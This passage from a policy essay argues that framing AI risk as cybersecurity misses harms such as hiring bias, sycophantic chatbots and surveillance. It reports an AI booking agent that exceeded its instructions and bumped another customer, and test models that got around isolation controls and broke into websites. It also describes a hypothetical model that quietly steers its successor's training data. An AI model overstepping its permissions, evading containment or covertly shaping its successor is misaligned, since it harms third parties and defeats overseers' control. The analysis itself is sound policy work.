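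None of this shows what happens inside an organisation. A hospital with a fixed budget for checking its AI systems might pay for a security audit by cancelling a test of whether its triage model works equally well for all patients. It might instead pay for both, or discover during the audit a triage model that nobody has tested. Comparing what similar organisations spend before and after they adopt a security standard would help show whether security audits displace other tests.

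The conclusion also needs a further assumption, that nobody else deals with these harms. Whether that is true depends on the harm.

### Six cases

A retailer might train a model on ten years of its own hiring decisions to rank job applicants, and the model might rank older people lower because the managers did. A security review would catch a badly protected database, or an applicant's attempt to hide instructions in a CV. It would miss the age bias, because nobody has tampered with the model and only authorised staff use it. To find the bias, someone has to compare scores by age, which means keeping personal data that a security reviewer might prefer the company to delete.

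Equality bodies, employment courts and data protection authorities have power over discrimination by hiring software. American applicants can also sue. Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening software contributed to his rejection from more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed him to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination case.

A chatbot can harm a user through an ordinary conversation. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, within days of releasing it because the update had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI admitted that it had encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive actions. A man in a manic episode might tell such a chatbot that he has stopped taking his medication, and be congratulated. A security review would establish that no stranger could read the conversation or take over his account,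 but it would miss the harm because the intended model answered the intended user over a secure connection.

Finding mental health harm from chatbots takes clinicians and tests that run over many conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That was more than 500,000 people at the time, though the figure doesn't show how many of them the chatbot had made worse. Consumer protection agencies and courts have the clearest authority over this kind of harm. Medical regulators usually have authority only if a company markets its chatbot for treatment.

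An AI agent has already exceeded its instructions at an Australian gym. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing ABC News, a user wanted a place in a class, and an AI assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. The user hadn't explicitly approved the method.

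A security review would probably have caught much of this. Reviewers of the booking system could have found the weakness that let one customer change another's place, and reviewers of the assistant could have required the user to approve each change. They might still have missed that the assistant would push in front of other people, which would be a problem even on a website with no flaws. ASD can only give advice about this behaviour. Police would struggle to use computer crime law, which usually requires a person who knew that the access was unauthorised.

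In response, ASD repeated its advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. But booking a gym class is a very low-risk task. The problem came from what the assistant could access and how it carried out the task, so ASD's advice to have a person approve its actions was more useful.

Training can also give a model goals that its developer didn't intend. Developers shape a model's goals indirectly, by rewarding some of its behaviour, and the model may learn something different from what they meant, such as pleasing whoever scores its answers. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model to pursue such a goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed could use the model but couldn't examine its weights or training data.

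A security review would check that nobody had poisoned the training data or replaced the weights, and would limit what the finished model could reach. It would miss a goal that the model acquired from the developer's own training. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient to contain an AI system that escapes human oversight. It adds that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

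Few authorities have power over the goals a model acquires in training. The European Commission can demand access to the most advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the expertise but lacks that power. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development itself, but says the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

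Mass surveillance differs from the other cases because better security can make it worse. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026), testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, describes how a language model could infer that someone attends a particular mosque from their visits to its website, reactions to its social media posts and phone location during prayers. Tracking one person used to take so much work that everyone else was protected, and AI removes much of that work.

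The main danger of a government surveillance system is that the government itself will misuse it. A security review would miss this because the government is the authorised user, though it would catch a leak or a clerk who looked up a former partner. Strong confidentiality would keep information about the system from foreign spies, but it could also keep it from people who might challenge the system. Guariglia objects that government secrecy and companies' trade secrets together hide training data and decisions from plaintiffs and independent auditors. Courts, legislatures and data protection authorities can restrain surveillance, but the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for national security.

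The last case, a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, does have an attacker, but the targets are people rather than computers. A security review would catch a thief copying the weights, and might catch a trick that gets past the model's safeguards. It would not measure how much the model's answers add to what a biology student could find in a library, which only biologists can judge. In May 2025, Anthropic both strengthened its defences against theft and added filters for dangerous biology, because it couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make such weapons.

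Mythos became good at hacking as a side effect of Anthropic training it to write software. An article in Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, warns that models trained for biological research could similarly become useful to criminals. The hacking tests under Executive Order 14409 wouldn't detect that risk. AI safety institutes do test for biological risks, and health authorities control access to dangerous pathogens, but neither can stop an American company from releasing a model.

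### What three agency documents cover

The agencies' own guidance covers only some of these cases. The table compares the October practices, the May guidance on agents and the French risk analysis. Where a harm is listed as outside the October definition, the event would not count as a control incident.

| Harm | NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | ASD's ACSC and partners, May 2026 | ANSSI and partners, February 2025 |
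|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory hiring | Outside the definition if the system does as its operator instructs | Asks vendors and operators to monitor for bias. Omits discrimination | Asks users, operators and developers to watch for bias that "could impact cybersecurity" |
| Chatbot worsens mental illness | Outside the definition unless an agent acts without instructions | Names flattery by agents. Omits its effect on health | Omits |
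| Agent exceeds instructions | Names it, and assigns it to those who train or evaluate agents | Names it, and assigns it to developers, vendors and operators | Omits it as such, but advises limits on autonomy |
| Unintended goals | Covers the resulting actions | Names misaligned goals and deception. Developers test for loopholes, and operators watch for changes in goals | Omits, apart from general advice to check that systems work as intended |
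| Mass surveillance | Outside the definition if the operator orders it | Omits | Asks whether the purpose is legitimate. Omits surveillance |
| Biological weapons | Outside the definition if a malicious user requests the help | Omits, apart from general tests for unexpected abilities | Omits |

ASD's ACSC and its partners list bias beside "other anomalous patterns" that operators should monitor, but a hiring model that has preferred younger people since its first day shows no anomaly. ANSSI and its partners do ask organisations to collect data fairly and obey the law, so a careful reader might still find the problem, though a less careful one could mark the requirement as met because the bias had no effect on cybersecurity.

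The October practices cover AI agents that misbehave without being told to, but not harm that the operator ordered. An agency writing about computer security has no duty to cover psychiatry or employment law. These omissions do damage only if a buyer treats the document as a complete list of risks.

### Does calling it security change the politics?

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes what happens when governments start to treat an issue as a matter of security, a process it calls securitisation. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, such as the state. If the audience accepts this, the government can, with less debate, take exceptional measures that people would normally resist. The theory applies whether the threat is real or imagined, because it concerns what the declaration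 allows people to do. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where opponents can argue and bargain.

Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum applied the theory to cybersecurity in 2009 and added that outsiders find it hard to object when experts present a political choice as a technical one. The point applies well to AI. In *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026) similarly worry that the word "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices in Congress.

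The June 2026 export order fits securitisation theory best, because the Commerce Department cited national security and skipped interagency review. The NSA's request to pause cryptography research also fits, since it interrupted lawful work. But the theory requires an audience that accepts the security claim, and in both cases officials acted before most of the audience knew about it, so "secrecy" may describe these episodes better than "securitisation".

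Other events fit the security framing badly. Executive Order 14409 calls advanced AI a security matter but makes testing voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. Britain renamed its institute without giving it emergency powers. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the company went to court and won one of its two cases. A government that had fully securitised AI would have faced much less resistance.

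The public debate hasn't narrowed much either. At the June hearing where Guariglia testified, Democrats raised civil liberties, surveillance and privacy, while Republicans stressed competition with China and the protection of infrastructure, according to the law firm Pillsbury's summary. Fidler and Kristoffersen describe three bills that would put different parties in charge. One would let the Secretary of Homeland Security slow or halt frontier models, and another would leave that power to private actors. The third would give authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors, to keep AI governance from being "buried inside the national security apparatus".

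Some security specialists have also tried to calm the debate. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complained that people are using cybersecurity "as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, rejected a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, objecting that it didn't explain how the swarm would survive or escape the police. These experts played down the threat, whereas the theory would lead us to expect the profession that gains most from a security threat to exaggerate it.

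Security arguments may do more harm by lowering standards than by silencing critics. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the AI arms race has weakened long-established principles of safety engineering that would rule out many AI systems for military use as too unsafe and insecure. A government that rushes to deploy such systems for the sake of security could therefore put soldiers and civilians in more danger.

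A broader idea of security would cover more of the six cases, but not all. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would treat AI like nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, with official hazard levels and independent examiners inside companies. Health agencies would help set the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This system would address the biologist's concerns and the agent's misconduct, but not the cases of the rejected job applicant and the man in a manic episode.

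### Can security methods handle a failure without an attacker?

Defenders of the security approach can point out that their profession has always dealt with trusted people who do damage. A bank can require a second signature on large payments without knowing whether an employee is dishonest, careless or confused. Security specialists call this managing insider threats, and the same controls work on an AI agent whatever its reasons. Resilience planners go further by assuming that something will fail and preparing backups, manual procedures and ways to reverse mistakes.

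The summer's incidents support this reply. *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, November 2026) blames companies that neglected basic precautions when they tested models on systems connected to the internet. The models broke into many websites, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI research, and the Australian healthcare system. The companies monitored the tests poorly, so they did not detect most of the break-ins until long afterwards. McKinney and Python think common-sense security would probably have prevented the break-ins.

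OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives a slightly different account. It says the company's models had reduced safeguards for the test, got around controls meant to isolate them, and reached Hugging Face although nobody had told them to target it. The accounts are compatible, since a control can exist and still be too weak. But even a developer that follows every familiar practice will eventually test a model that is better at finding gaps than the people who built the controls.

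People disagree about how much that matters. Matt Tait, a former GCHQ specialist quoted by Johnson, says there is "zero chance" that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run elsewhere, because they need machines that exist only in data centres. That is a good answer to the fear that nobody could shut the models down, but it is less reassuring about an agent that does damage over the internet from the data centre before anyone thinks to shut it down.

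Insider-threat methods also depend on someone having specified what the agent may not do. Suppose a model with an unintended goal helps a developer choose training data for the next model, and consistently picks examples that will make its successor more like itself. Every choice is within its permissions, and the logs contain nothing unusual. Japan AISI's concern about hidden reasoning applies here, because staff who can't see the model's reasoning see only permitted actions and have no reason to investigate.

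The reply therefore succeeds for the gym assistant and for most of what happened in the summer of 2026. It partly succeeds for unintended goals, because limited access reduces the damage even if nobody finds the cause. It fails for the hiring model, the chatbot and the surveillance system, because all three can do harm without exceeding their permissions.

### Should the agencies' mandate be broader?

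A narrow mandate has advantages for privacy and free speech. To judge whether chatbots damage their users' mental health, the NCSC would need to study very private conversations, and it is part of an agency that intercepts communications. A broad mandate can also threaten free speech, as China's wide definition of "security" shows.

EFF has not asked cybersecurity agencies to take on these problems. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) urged Congress to focus any new law on the immediate risks demonstrated by the summer's incidents and to close gaps in existing law. They recommended familiar measures such as monitoring and better sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment). EFF wants separate legal limits on government surveillance. This combination makes sense because an agency with a narrow job can do it well without gaining powers that civil libertarians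 would later regret.

The security framing works only if people outside the agency know how little it covers, and buyers may mistake a security certificate for approval of the whole product. Agencies could correct this with little extra work by listing on each certificate the main harms the examiner did not consider and the authorities responsible for them.

### Do other regulators cover the rest?

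Other regulators cover some of what the security framing leaves out, sometimes well. Discrimination in hiring was illegal long before AI, and a rejected applicant doesn't need to understand a model to show that it treated older people worse. When the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, existing equality and data protection laws stayed in force. An AI-specific duty would mainly help applicants who don't know that a model rejected them.

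But a law protects people only if someone enforces it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. Biased models often discriminate this way. The EEOC then decided to close its pending disparate impact complaints. Applicants can still sue, as Mobley did, but few can afford a case that lasts for years.

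Regulators have begun to act on chatbots too. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. The same year, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million, partly because it had no effective way to check users' ages. These measures helped children more than adults with mental illnesses, and the Italian authority could act only because the company had also mishandled personal data.

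Legal coverage is much thinner for unintended goals. No applicant or patient can complain about a goal that a model hasn't yet acted on, so courts have little basis to act. Biological weapons are illegal almost everywhere, but the laws against them punish the people who make them and don't limit how much biology a model may explain.

The gap is widest for mass surveillance, because the government that would have to restrain it is also the customer. Anthropic tried to restrain the Pentagon by contract and lost the business. Even before language models, American agencies could buy personal data, such as phone locations, that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. AI makes those purchases far more useful. Guariglia wants Congress to ban the purchases and give its own members more access to classified information about how agencies use AI. The House passed a bill to ban them in 2024,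 219 to 199, and in June 2026 EFF was still asking Congress to make it law.
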